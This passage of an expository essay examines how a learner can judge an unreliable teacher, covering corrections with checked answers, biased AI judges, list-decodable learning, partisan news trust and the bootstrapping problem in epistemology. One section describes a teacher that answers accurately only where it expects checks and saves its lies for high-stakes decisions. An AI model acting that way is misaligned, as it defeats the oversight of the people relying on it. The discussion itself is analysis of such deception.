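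1.96 × √(variance of the teacher's errors / number checked + variance of the teacher's answers / number unchecked).

When there are many unchecked answers, the first term dominates, so the interval is narrow if the teacher is accurate. For the lenient teacher, with 100 checked verdicts and 10,000 unchecked ones, the margin is about 6 points either way. With the laboratory results alone, the margin would be 9.8 points, and the learner would need about 270 laboratory results to match the combined estimate.

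A bad teacher makes the interval wider, because subtracting its errors adds more noise than its answers remove. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the teacher's answers by a weight *w*, chosen from the data. The estimate becomes

*m* = *w* × (share of unchecked verdicts that are "true") + (share of checked statements that are true) − *w* × (share of checked verdicts that are "true").

The learner ignores the teacher when the weight *w* is 0 and uses the original method when *w* is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average even if the teacher is biased. The following margins assume that half the statements are true and that the learner uses the best weight.

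| Teacher | Margin with *w* = 1 | Margin with the best *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | ±1.0 points | ±1.0 points |
| Lenient (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 1) | ±6.0 | ±5.7 |
| Wrong on 20% of both kinds (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.8) | ±8.8 | ±7.9 |
| Flips a coin (*a* = *b* = 0.5) | ±13.9 | ±9.8 |

If the teacher answers by flipping a coin, its answers don't help, and the learner gets the same 9.8 points it would get from the laboratory alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that when predictions are uninformative, its formula for the number of checks a researcher needs reduces to the ordinary one. It warns that researchers who treat predictions as checked answers will plan studies that are too small.

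The figure for the perfect teacher is too optimistic for a learner that doesn't know the teacher is perfect. If the learner found no mistakes in 100 checks, the formula would estimate the variance of the teacher's errors as zero, but by the rule of three, the teacher could still be wrong 3% of the time.

Checked answers can also help train a model to judge individual questions. Hayes and colleagues, who estimated correct labels and error patterns together, found that a relatively small number of correct labels was usually enough for a useful model. They did not determine how many correct labels the learner needs to rule out the equivalent accounts.

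### When most of the reports may be false

So far the learner has used checks to correct a teacher's average error. The learner can also use a few checks to select the right account from a short list. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies data in which only a certain fraction of the points are real. The rest may be arbitrary, or an adversary may have chosen them to mislead the learner.

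Suppose 1,000 laboratories report the boiling point of a new compound. At least 300 are honest, and their measurements cluster around the true value. The rest, up to 700, can report anything they like. If they scatter their reports, the honest cluster is easy to spot. Their best strategy is to form similar clusters around false values, but they have only enough reports for two clusters of 300. The learner may therefore find clusters at 80°C, 95°C and 110°C, and can't tell from the reports which one is honest. One careful measurement of its own would show which it is.

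Charikar and colleagues use the term "list-decodable learning" for producing such a list with a guarantee that at least one entry is accurate, and "semi-verified learning" when the learner also has a small set of trusted points. They expect the number of trusted points needed to choose among *m* entries to grow only with the logarithm of *m*, so doubling the length of the list adds only a fixed number of checks.

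This is most useful when the learner has to estimate many quantities at once. If each laboratory reports 1,000 properties of the compound, the average of a few trusted reports gives a poor estimate of all 1,000 together, but it may be good enough to show which candidate on the list is closest. The lists produced by earlier methods had inaccurate entries, so a learner that chose the best entry could still end up with a large error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out this weakness and looks for methods that produce more accurate lists.

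Charikar and colleagues say that untrusted data can't reduce the number of trusted points needed unless we assume something about that data. Their results require that a substantial share of the data be real and that the real data not be too spread out. If a teacher learned everything it knows about metals from a bad textbook, all its answers about metals may be wrong. The correct account then isn't on the list of candidates, and the checks can at best show that every candidate is wrong.

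### Questions the learner can't check

A random sample represents only the questions it could have included. Suppose the laboratory can test only 2,000 of the 10,000 statements, and the teacher is right on 98% of those. The learner then knows that 1,960 of the verdicts are right, but the other 8,000 could all be wrong or all be right. The teacher's overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 19.6% to 99.6%. Testing the same 2,000 statements more carefully would not narrow this range.

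Assumptions about the unchecked questions do narrow it.

| Assumption about the 8,000 unchecked verdicts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% to 99.6% |
| At least half are right | 59.6% to 99.6% |
| Accuracy is at most 10 points lower than on the checked ones | 90.0% to 99.6% |
| Accuracy is the same as on the checked ones | 98.0% |

The last assumption is often doubtful, because questions that are easy to check may also be easy to answer. A chemistry teacher may have seen the answers to the checkable questions in the same sources where the learner can look them up. Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same distribution, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some settings where they don't.

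Researchers sometimes have to assume, without being able to test it, that error rates measured on a small checked sample also hold for the full set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to decide whether points made by different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs that the researchers had checked, the judge recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. But the checked pairs all involved AI reviews, while the full set included pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over "plausible but untested".

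*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such an assumption can fail badly. Two language models judged two other models' answers to mathematics and biology questions. The table gives *b* − *a* for each judge. This difference is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

| Subject | Judge | *b* − *a* on Gemma 3 12B's answers | *b* − *a* on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
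|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen than when they came from Gemma. An evaluator who measured a judge's error rates on one model and reused them for the other would therefore apply the wrong correction. Fiedler found a case in which this made the better model look like the worse one, with an interval that excluded the true value.

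For example, suppose model X is right 60% of the time and model Y 50% of the time. The judge has *a* = 0.3 for both, but *b* is 0.6 for X and 0.8 for Y, so it passes 48% of X's answers and 55% of Y's. If the evaluator uses the rates measured on Y for both models, the corrected accuracies are (0.48 − 0.3)/0.5 = 36% for X and (0.55 − 0.3)/0.5 = 50% for Y. The correction doubles Y's apparent lead from 7 points to 14, although Y is the worse model.

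Because the formula divides by *b* − *a*, the same mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is poor. In one of Fiedler's simulations, reusing the rates eventually made comparisons less accurate than leaving the judge's verdicts uncorrected. Methods that used checked answers from each model remained fairly stable. Checking some answers from every model also lets the evaluator see whether the error rates differ, but it takes much of the labour that sharing the rates was meant to save. If the measured rates don't clearly differ, the sample may be too small to show a difference.

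### How children test informants

Children make a similar inference when they learn words. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Koenig, Clément and Harris showed three- and four-year-olds two people, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. The two then gave different names to objects the children had never seen. Children who could consistently identify which person had been right or wrong tended to accept the accurate person's new names, while those who could not showed no clear preference.

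Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, varied how often each of two people was right about four familiar objects. Four-year-olds favoured the more accurate person in every condition, even when one had been right three times and the other once. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the two had made no mistakes. Koenig and Harris (2005) found that preschoolers could extend this trust to non-verbal information about unfamiliar objects.

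Four correct answers are weak evidence of one informant's reliability, because they rule out only error rates above 53% at 95% confidence. But the children had an easier task, because they only had to decide which of two people was more likely to be right.

A test with familiar words is also better at exposing bad informants than at identifying good ones. An adult who can't name a ball probably doesn't know the name of a rare tool either, unless the mistake was a joke. But nearly every adult can name a ball, including those who know nothing about tools. Similarly, a chemistry teacher who knows the formula for water may not be reliable on harder questions. To find out whether a teacher is reliable on hard questions, the learner needs checked answers to some of them, or at least a reason to think that success on easier questions predicts success on hard ones.

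### Carrying a correction from one domain to another

*Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, September 2026) uses checked answers in one domain to correct a biased teacher in another. A language model, the student, learns from a more capable model, the teacher. A verifier can score any answer to a set of source questions, but no one can score answers to the target questions, which the student will face. According to Hu and colleagues, this happens in practice partly because checking mathematical reasoning step by step has required extensive human labour, and because models that score answers have proved less accurate in some languages than in others.

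The method alternates between correcting the teacher and training the student. To correct the teacher, it takes the beginning of one of the teacher's answers to a source question and compares two possible next tokens (words or parts of words), one proposed by the teacher and one by the student. It picks one, a third model completes the answer, and the verifier scores it. High-scoring answers are more likely to count towards the correction. Over many rounds, this shows how the teacher's preferences between tokens should change. The student then learns to imitate the corrected teacher on the target questions.

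In one constructed example, the target questions are eight true/false questions in two groups of four, and the student can't tell the questions within a group apart. The answer is "true" for three questions in one group and two in the other. The teacher leans the right way on six questions and slightly towards "true" on the other two, one of which is false. A student that copies the teacher says "true" 58% of the time in the first group and 57% in the second, while the best student would say it 62% and 50% of the time. The source questions show how much weight to give a feature that separates the two uncertain questions, so the corrected teacher leads the student to the best answer.

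This works because the authors assume that the same set of weights describes the best answers in both domains. They think this is natural where the rules of correctness don't change, as in mathematics or computer code. They also allow the assumption to be only approximately true, in which case the student may lose up to an additional

2*λHδ*.

Here *H* is the maximum length of an answer, *λ* is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model, and *δ* is the largest error in the logarithm of any word's probability when the learner applies the source correction to the target questions. If *H* = 100, *λ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.02, where the best possible score for an answer is 1. If *δ* = 0.1, the limit is 2, which is too large to be useful.

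The learner can't measure *δ* from the source questions, because *δ* depends on the best answers to the target questions. If the teacher is too lenient about acids and too strict about polymers, a correction learned from acids would make the teacher's verdicts on polymers even stricter. Hu and colleagues prove their results mathematically and leave tests on real language models to future work.

### Is it enough to know where the teacher is biased?

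The learner might not need the correct answers if it knew which questions the teacher gets systematically wrong. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper on training AI systems with human preferences, Gaikwad (2025) claims that a flag marking these questions is enough, even if it doesn't reveal any of the correct answers.

The paper imagines two possible worlds. They differ only on the flagged questions, where answer A is better in one world and answer B in the other. The learner sees labels that show which answer people preferred. In the latest version, dated 15 September 2025, a label favours the better answer with probability 1/2 + *ε* in one world and 1/2 − *ε* in the other. With *ε* = 0.1, this gives:

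| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | A | B |
| Chance that a label favours the better answer | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that a label favours A | 60% | 60% |

In World 1, people tend to recognise that A is better, and in World 2, they tend to prefer A although B is better. Reversing both the reward and the bias leaves the data unchanged, as it did for the perverse planner. The flag shows the learner which labels to examine, but 60% of them will favour A in either world.

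Gaikwad's proof reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that the learner observes a quantity that averages 1/2 + *ε* in one world and 1/2 − *ε* in the other. How often labels favour the better answer is such a quantity, but the learner can't observe this without already knowing which answer is better.

An earlier version of the paper defines the labels differently. People tend to prefer the worse answer in both worlds, so labels favour A 40% of the time if A is better and 60% of the time if B is. The learner can now tell the worlds apart and should choose the answer people like less. But to do this it must know that the bias reverses people's preferences, not just where they are biased.

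The same problem affects the paper's claim about how hard it is to learn without a flag. Gaikwad's theorem gives a minimum loss that shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, although the abstract describes it as proof that the learner needs exponentially many samples. If 1% of questions are biased and *ε* = 0.1, the theorem implies that the learner needs at least about 1,100 comparisons, a modest number, to reduce its loss to a tenth of the loss from choosing for the wrong world. But this result also assumes that the labels differ between the worlds. Under the latest definition they don't, so no number of comparisons would be enough.

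A flag can still make a small set of checked answers more useful by showing the learner which questions to check. If 1% of the questions are biased, 100 random checks will include only about one biased question, while a learner with a perfect flag could use all 100 checks on biased questions. In this simple model, one of those checks would be enough to tell which world the learner is in. Gaikwad recommends estimating the size of the bias from comparisons that someone has independently settled, which would also show its direction. Real teachers may err in different directions on different kinds of flagged questions, and the learner would then need checks for each kind.

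### A teacher that knows which answers the learner will check

A teacher with its own aims may be accurate only where it expects a check. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses a related problem, in which a decision maker relies repeatedly on an informed adviser who may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The decision maker eventually finds out whether each piece of advice was true, so an enemy caught lying loses its influence. The enemy therefore has a reason to build trust by telling the truth about minor matters, then lie when the stakes are high.

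A correct answer is a reason to trust the adviser more only if an enemy might have lied on that question. Suppose the decision maker thinks a friend and an enemy are equally likely. If an enemy would lie on one minor question in ten, 20 correct answers to minor questions raise the probability of a friend to 89%. If an enemy would always tell the truth on minor questions, the probability stays at 50% no matter how many of them the adviser answers correctly.

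The chemistry teacher could exploit the learner in the same way. If it knows that the laboratory can test only the 2,000 statements about acids, it can answer those carefully and answer the rest however it likes. Its overall accuracy could then be as low as 19.6%, the bottom of the range, even though it passes 98% of the checks.

The usual reply is that checks should be random and unannounced. The learner can collect all 10,000 verdicts, then randomly draw 100 to send to the laboratory. The teacher can't treat these differently because they hadn't been chosen when it answered. If the teacher makes no mistakes on them, the 3% limit holds whatever its motives. Random checks can also discourage lying. If each answer has a 1% chance of being checked, a lie isn't worthwhile when the teacher's loss from getting caught would be more than 100 times its gain from the lie.

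Checking a random sample works only if the learner could have checked any of the answers. Testing random acid statements doesn't help if the teacher knows that the laboratory can't test polymers. The learner would have to find a way to test at least a few polymer statements, even at great expense, and keep the teacher from knowing which ones.

Random checks are also likely to miss rare lies. If the teacher lies about only the 20 most important statements, 100 random checks have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and the 3% limit is still correct. The learner can improve its chances by checking important statements more often. If it can identify a group of 200 statements that contains all 20 lies and checks 100 of the group at random, it will almost certainly find a lie.

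A good result also applies only to the answers the learner sampled from, and the teacher may behave differently next time. In Sobel's model, the decision maker learns the truth about every piece of advice, but only after acting on it. An enemy can therefore save its lie for the most important decision, and the decision maker will discover it too late. For such a decision, the learner has to check the answer before relying on it, however good the teacher's record is.

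## Can the learner's own judgement serve as the check?

A learner that can't have any answers tested may still have its own opinions about them. Suppose the chemistry learner has picked up some chemistry elsewhere, and its guesses about whether a statement is true are right 55% of the time. It can grade a teacher by how often the teacher agrees with these guesses. If the learner's mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's, a teacher who is right 85% of the time will agree with the learner on 53.5% of the statements, and one who is right 65% of the time will agree on 51.5%. With enough statements, the learner can tell which teacher is better, even though it knows less chemistry than either.

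The calculation is the same as for several independent teachers, except that one of the sources is the learner itself, and it requires the learner to already know its own accuracy. The two rates of agreement are only two percentage points apart, so if the learner shares some mistakes with the worse teacher, that teacher may agree with it more often than the better one does.

### How a slight bias can mislead

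Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, study a learner who follows the news but never finds out the truth about any issue. Each period brings a new issue, such as how well masks prevent the spread of a disease or how much fraud there was in an election. The truth about each issue is a number. The learner forms its own estimate from reasoning, memory or direct experience, then sees a source's report. Each issue also has a conservative position and an opposite liberal one. The model assumes that neither side is closer to the truth on average.

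Each source has an accuracy, which is the correlation between its reports and the truth, and a bias, which is the correlation between its reports and the conservative position. Both range from −1 to 1, and a source with zero accuracy is useless. The learner's own judgement, which it uses to check the sources, also has an accuracy and a bias. The learner knows that this judgement is often wrong but is certain that it has zero bias. Gentzkow and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that people are unaware of their own biases or underestimate them.

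If the source and the learner have no other errors in common, the correlation between the source's reports and the learner's estimates is

(yardstick's accuracy × source's accuracy) + (yardstick's bias × source's bias).

The learner can measure this correlation. Because it believes the second term is zero, it divides the result by the accuracy of its yardstick to find the accuracy of the source. What it actually gets is

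source's accuracy + (yardstick's bias × source's bias) / yardstick's accuracy.

When the yardstick is unbiased, the second term disappears and the learner gets the right answer. A weak yardstick only makes learning slower. If its accuracy is 0.1, the learner can estimate a source's accuracy to within about 0.2 after 10,000 issues and about 0.02 after a million.

If the learner's own judgement is biased, using it as the check causes an error that testing more issues can't remove, and dividing by a small accuracy makes that error larger. For example, the learner's reasoning might have an accuracy of 0.1 and a slight conservative bias of 0.05, and the learner might not know which positions are conservative.

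| Source | Accuracy | Bias | Correlation with yardstick | Accuracy as it looks to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.70 |
| Conservative | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Liberal | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.015 | −0.15 |

The learner prefers the conservative source to the neutral one, although the neutral source is more than twice as accurate. It also concludes that the liberal source is slightly worse than useless, even though that source is exactly as accurate as the conservative one. Gentzkow and colleagues state their result for sources whose accuracy and bias add up to at most 1 in absolute value. The two partisan sources here exceed that limit, but the proof requires only that no source look more than perfectly accurate.

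The learner would do better to ignore all sources than to follow the conservative one. It estimates the truth by multiplying each report by the accuracy it attributes to the source. If the truth and the reports are scaled to have a variance of 1, always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 1. Following the neutral source would reduce this to 0.51. Following the conservative source raises it to 1.11, though the learner believes its error is 0.44.

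A second learner with an equally slight liberal bias would choose the liberal source for the same reason. If the two sources' remaining errors are unrelated, the learners' estimates have a correlation of −0.72, so when one thinks an effect is unusually large, the other usually thinks it is unusually small. They can disagree this much however many reports they have read, even though each learner's own reasoning is only slightly biased.

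*Learning News Bias* (Hu, Kovach and Li, 2023) describes a different distortion, in which a viewer misjudges every unfamiliar source by the same amount. The paper treats bias as a constant that a source adds to every report. Suppose a viewer believes a familiar channel is neutral, when it actually adds 1 to the truth in the conservative direction. If the channel's random errors vary as much as the truth does, the viewer will eventually judge every unfamiliar source to be 0.5 more liberal than it is. The viewer can still rank the unfamiliar sources correctly from liberal to conservative, but a neutral one will look liberal. A more precise channel would increase the distortion, because the viewer would rely on it more. With a quarter of the error variance, the distortion would be 0.8.

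### Can the learner allow for its own bias?

Gentzkow and colleagues prove that without something to check sources against, the learner can't rule out any level of accuracy for any source, from always right to always wrong. The learner therefore checks them against its own reasoning, which it is certain is unbiased. A source that the learner trusts completely from the start could play the same role, and their examples are a person's mother, the Bible and scientists.

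Admitting to a small bias doesn't necessarily help. The main results still hold when the learner is certain that it has a particular bias, as long as that bias is small enough. If the learner is uncertain about its bias, much of the identification problem returns. Suppose it thinks its bias could be anything from −0.05 to 0.05, and it doesn't know how far any source leans. The conservative source's correlation of 0.075 is then compatible with any accuracy from 0.27 to 0.93, and the neutral source's correlation of 0.070 with any accuracy from 0.21 to 0.91. The learner avoids preferring the worse source, but it can no longer tell which source is better.

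The learner would not notice its bias even if it knew which positions were conservative. It would see a correlation of 0.05 between these positions and its own estimates. But because it is certain that its reasoning is unbiased, it would take this as evidence about the world and conclude that the truth has a correlation of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 with the conservative position. It would then expect accurate sources to sound conservative. Since the neutral source doesn't, the learner would think that source has a liberal bias of about 0.40. It would also estimate the conservative source's bias as 0.61 instead of 0.9.

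The same certainty can make the learner overconfident when it has to estimate the accuracy of its own reasoning as well. Suppose there is a neutral source that always reports the truth. Its reports have a correlation of 0.1 with the learner's estimates, so if the learner's accuracy is 0.1, the source must be perfect. But the learner also thinks the truth leans conservative, while this source's reports don't lean either way, so the source can't be perfect. The learner could resolve the contradiction by admitting that it is biased, but it has excluded that possibility. The only way left is to conclude that its own reasoning is more accurate than it is, at least

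√(0.1² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.112.

If the learner adopts this figure, the perfect source appears to have an accuracy of only 0.1/0.112, or about 0.89. A source with an accuracy of 0.89 and a conservative bias of 0.45 would look perfect. The learner is only slightly overconfident here, but with the same bias and a real accuracy of 0.02, it would rate its own accuracy at 0.054 or more. In this model, biased learners can become overconfident but never underconfident, and unbiased learners become neither.

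### Does it help to see diverse sources?

Gentzkow and colleagues find that showing partisans a wider range of sources can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or increase it, although people often suggest that it would lead partisans to trust the right sources.

Suppose a conservative and a liberal learner each have an accuracy of 0.1, with biases of 0.05 and −0.05. Both know which positions are conservative, and both have access to a perfect neutral source and two partisan sources with opposite biases. None of the sources makes random errors, so a partisan source with a bias of 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.8, and one with a bias of 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.44. In the table, disagreement is a quarter of the average squared difference between the learners' estimates, which ranges from 0 to 1.

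| Bias of the partisan sources | Disagreement if each learner follows the source it trusts most | Disagreement if each learner sees all three |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.6 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| ±0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |

When the partisan sources are moderate, each learner trusts the one on its own side more than the neutral source, and seeing all three reduces disagreement. When the partisan sources are extreme, both learners prefer the neutral source and agree completely if they follow only that one. But if they see all three, each can combine the reports into a mixture that fits its own reasoning better than any single source does. The conservative learner's mixture leans conservative. The learners still disagree, even though both have the same complete information, including the exact truth.

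Competition can also create sources that suit biased learners. In another part of the model, news outlets earn more from viewers who trust them. With equal numbers of biased viewers on each side, a monopolist chooses to be neutral. When entry is cheap and there are enough potential competitors, some outlets adopt exactly the bias that makes them look perfect to one side.

### When the learner's judgement comes from the teacher

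So far, the learner's bias has come from somewhere other than the teacher it is grading, but learners often get their opinions from the teacher. In the extreme case, the chemistry learner has memorised all 10,000 of the teacher's verdicts, so its judgement matches the teacher's every time. Two judges with unrelated mistakes can agree on everything only if both are always right or both are always wrong. A learner that regards its judgement as independent will therefore conclude that the teacher is perfect, even if the teacher flipped a coin for each answer.

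If a learner's own judgement is weak, copying even a few of the teacher's verdicts can mislead it about the teacher's reliability. Suppose the teacher is right 65% of the time. The learner repeats the teacher's verdict on some statements and guesses on the rest, getting 55% of those guesses right. It knows its overall accuracy but assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's.

| Share of answers copied from the teacher | Agreement | Teacher's accuracy as it looks to the learner |
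|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 65% |
| 1% | 52.0% | 69% |
| 5% | 53.9% | 86% |
| 10% | 56.4% | Above 100% |

Copying one answer in 20 makes a mediocre teacher look better than the teacher who was right 85% of the time. Copying one in 10 produces an impossible accuracy estimate, from which the learner could notice that the mistakes aren't independent. But a learner that is unsure of its own accuracy can explain the same agreement by raising its estimate of that accuracy.

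The check is much harder to distort when the learner's judgement is accurate, but an accurate learner has less need of a teacher. If the learner's guesses were right 90% of the time, copying 5% of its answers would raise the teacher's apparent accuracy only from 65% to 68%.

A learner can limit the damage by grading the teacher before learning from it. If the learner writes down its guesses before seeing any of the teacher's verdicts, it can't have copied them from those verdicts. This doesn't protect the learner from errors that it and the teacher both picked up earlier from the same bad textbook.

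### Checking a source against itself

Philosophers have discussed the extreme case using an example that Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. A driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to believe that it is reliable and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. One day the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full. Since the reading matches her conclusion, she notes that the gauge was right. After doing this every day for some time, she has a long list of correct readings and infers that the gauge is reliable.

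Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. The gauge, Roxanne's eyesight and her reasoning are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems committed to saying that she has learned something about the gauge. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

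We can't always avoid such circles by using another source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains William Alston's argument that we can't show that our basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory, are reliable without relying on them at some point. If we test our eyesight by checking whether past observations were correct, we have to make further observations. Alston called this epistemic circularity. We have to assume that perception is reliable to accept the argument's premises, even though its reliability isn't one of them.

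Alston thought that if perception is in fact reliable, such an argument can justify us in believing that it is. But he added that this is "a stone instead of bread", because the same is true of crystal balls. If they are reliable, using one to check their record can justify us in believing that they are. The argument therefore doesn't help us separate sources we should trust from those we shouldn't. Thomas Reid made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

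### A test that can't fail

Titelbaum argues in *Tell Me You Love Me* that Roxanne's procedure is flawed partly because it can't produce evidence against the gauge. Whatever the gauge reads, she will conclude that the reading matches the tank. He calls this a no-lose investigation, which is one where the investigator starts without justification for a claim, knows that the investigation won't justify the opposite claim, and knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. He argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, except in some cases, such as those involving memory loss.

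In his example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had many, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The king then hears an evening of romantic stories, all of which happen to be true. The king has learned nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard such stories whether or not it was true.

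Bayes' rule gives the same result. Evidence changes a learner's trust only if good and bad teachers differ in how likely they are to produce it. Roxanne is certain to record a match whether or not the gauge works, so the matches shouldn't change her trust. The same applies to the learner that has memorised its teacher's verdicts.

Roxanne might still detect some faults. If the gauge jumped from "full" to "empty" and back during a short drive, she would have reason to doubt it. Titelbaum excludes such clues by supposing that her brother uses or partly refills the car each day, so that no pattern of readings would be surprising. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related suggestion by Alvin Goldman about vision. If our eyes were unreliable at random, we would notice because we would form many inconsistent beliefs, but if they were systematically wrong, we would go on thinking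 they were reliable. In practice, checking a source against itself, as with repeated and linked questions, can expose noise and contradictions but not a consistent error.

An outside check, such as a dipstick in the tank, can disagree with the gauge, which Roxanne's list can't do. Titelbaum points out that philosophers who call for independent checks say little about what makes a check independent. The example of the copied answers suggests one requirement, which is that the check's readings should not come from the source being checked. If Roxanne had marked the levels on the dipstick by looking at the gauge, the two would agree even if the gauge always showed twice as much fuel as there was.

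### Do we have to trust some sources by default?

If we have to know that a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it, it is hard to see how we could ever start. To find out whether the source is reliable, we would first have to know that some of its reports are true. We could check those reports against another source, but we would first have to know that the second source is reliable too, and we would eventually run out of sources. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping therefore leads to scepticism.

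Some philosophers conclude that the ban on circular reasoning is too strict. Jonathan Weisberg recommended rejecting the type of reasoning behind bootstrapping altogether, but Douven and Kelp reply in *Proper bootstrapping* that relatively modest restrictions are enough. Altschul (2012) argues in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem* that requiring people to know a source is reliable before they can gain knowledge from it demands too much intellectual sophistication. For example, a young child seems to know that there is a dog in the room without having considered whether their own eyes are reliable.

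Crispin Wright proposed that we are entitled to trust our basic sources without evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise we couldn't investigate anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it practical to trust these sources but gives no reason to think they are accurate. A chemistry learner with only one teacher might have no better option than to believe the teacher, but the teacher could still be teaching from a bad textbook.

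The question is more pressing for testimony, since we can often choose whom to believe. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, uses the term "credulists" for those who think we can sometimes be justified in believing a speaker whose reliability is open to question. "Incredulists" think we first need some reason to believe the speaker is reliable.

Barnett argues that credulists will find it hard to maintain that Roxanne may believe the gauge when it reads "full" but may not conclude that it is reliable. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly be neutral about whether the gauge was right that day. If she is justified in believing that it was right on each of ten days, it is hard to deny that she may believe it made no errors in that period, and ten days without an error are evidence of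 reliability. Barnett therefore concludes that the mistake is believing the gauge in the first place. In his view, we shouldn't rely on a questionable source's testimony about anything, so the problem is not special to using it to judge its own reliability.

His other example involves Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a man whether he is a knight, and the man says yes. If the three types were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are now 40% for a knight, 40% for a knave and 20% for a fool. A fool is now less likely because he would have said no half the time. But knights and knaves both always say yes to this question, so the answer doesn't help Raymond tell them apart. They are mirror images, like the chemistry teacher who is always right and the one who is always wrong.

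Using probabilities also makes default trust less troubling. Suppose Roxanne starts out 80% confident that the gauge always matches the tank, with a 20% chance that it never does. When it reads "full", she should be 80% confident that the tank is full. After ten days, she should be 80% confident that all ten readings were right, and still 80% confident in the gauge. She goes wrong if she treats each reading as certain and then counts it as a success for the gauge. She can use default trust as a prior and act on it, but the gauge's own readings can't increase it.

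### What this means for trained models

An AI model is rarely in Roxanne's position, because much of its knowledge comes from sources other than its teacher. A language model has usually read a great deal of text before developers train it on people's ratings. If the raters believe a bad chemistry textbook and the model has read better ones, its judgement may expose their mistakes. But the model may also have read many pages that repeat the bad textbook's mistakes.

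Studies of language models suggest that training models separately doesn't make their mistakes independent enough for this purpose. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. If a model and its teacher were each right about 80% of true/false statements and their errors had this correlation, they would agree on 80.5% of the statements, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. A model that assumed independence would estimate the teacher's accuracy at 101% and conclude that the teacher was almost always right.

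Shared mistakes had a similar effect in Kim and colleagues' study, where models that graded other models' answers scored the weaker models too highly. A more capable learner isn't necessarily a better check, since larger image classifiers can reproduce the mistakes in their labels more closely than smaller ones.

A model can sometimes correct a wrong label. Crowdworkers checked ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues' method had flagged as possible errors, and found that just over half were wrong. But a majority of the workers supported the model's suggested replacement for only 26% of the checked labels. The model was better at flagging possible errors than at correcting them.

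In a more recent study of forecasting by Yuan and colleagues (2026), a language model that reconciled contradictory forecasts using its own judgement made them less accurate, while a smaller model trained on earlier questions with known outcomes made them more accurate. The models and methods differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a model's judgement about which answer to change may be unhelpful until someone has tested it against real outcomes.

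A model's judgement can also depend on what the question mentions. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, irrelevant remarks made forecasts less coherent. A developer who wants to know whether a model independently agrees with a rater is therefore safer asking the model before showing it the rating. For the same reason, the developer could use a copy of the model from before it was trained on that rater's answers.

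The learner's judgement may be most useful for choosing which answers to check. Suppose a teacher is correct on 90% of 10,000 true/false statements and a learner is correct on 80%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 2,600 statements, and the learner will be right on only 800 of these, so overruling the teacher every time would add more errors than it removed. But those 800 are four fifths of the teacher's 1,000 mistakes, so a laboratory could find most of the mistakes by testing only the disputed statements, which are about a quarter of the total. It wouldn't find any mistake that the learner had learned from the teacher, because the two agree on those statements.

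## What does evidence from the world add?

If a learner and its teacher both learned from a textbook that lists copper as an insulator, comparing their answers won't expose the mistake. But the learner can discover it by connecting a lamp to a battery with copper wire, because the lamp will light regardless of what either of them believes.

Evidence of this kind also includes whether a forecast comes true, whether a program runs or crashes, and what a measurement shows. These outcomes can serve as an anchor, as the laboratory's checks did, because two accounts that predict the same verdicts may predict different combinations of verdicts and outcomes. For example, if each "true" verdict predicts the result of an experiment, all of the perfect teacher's predictions will come true, but one in six of the lenient teacher's will fail.

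A laboratory test produces an outcome on demand for a claim the learner has picked. Many other outcomes arrive without effort by the learner, but it can't choose which claims they test.

### Separating noise from systematic error

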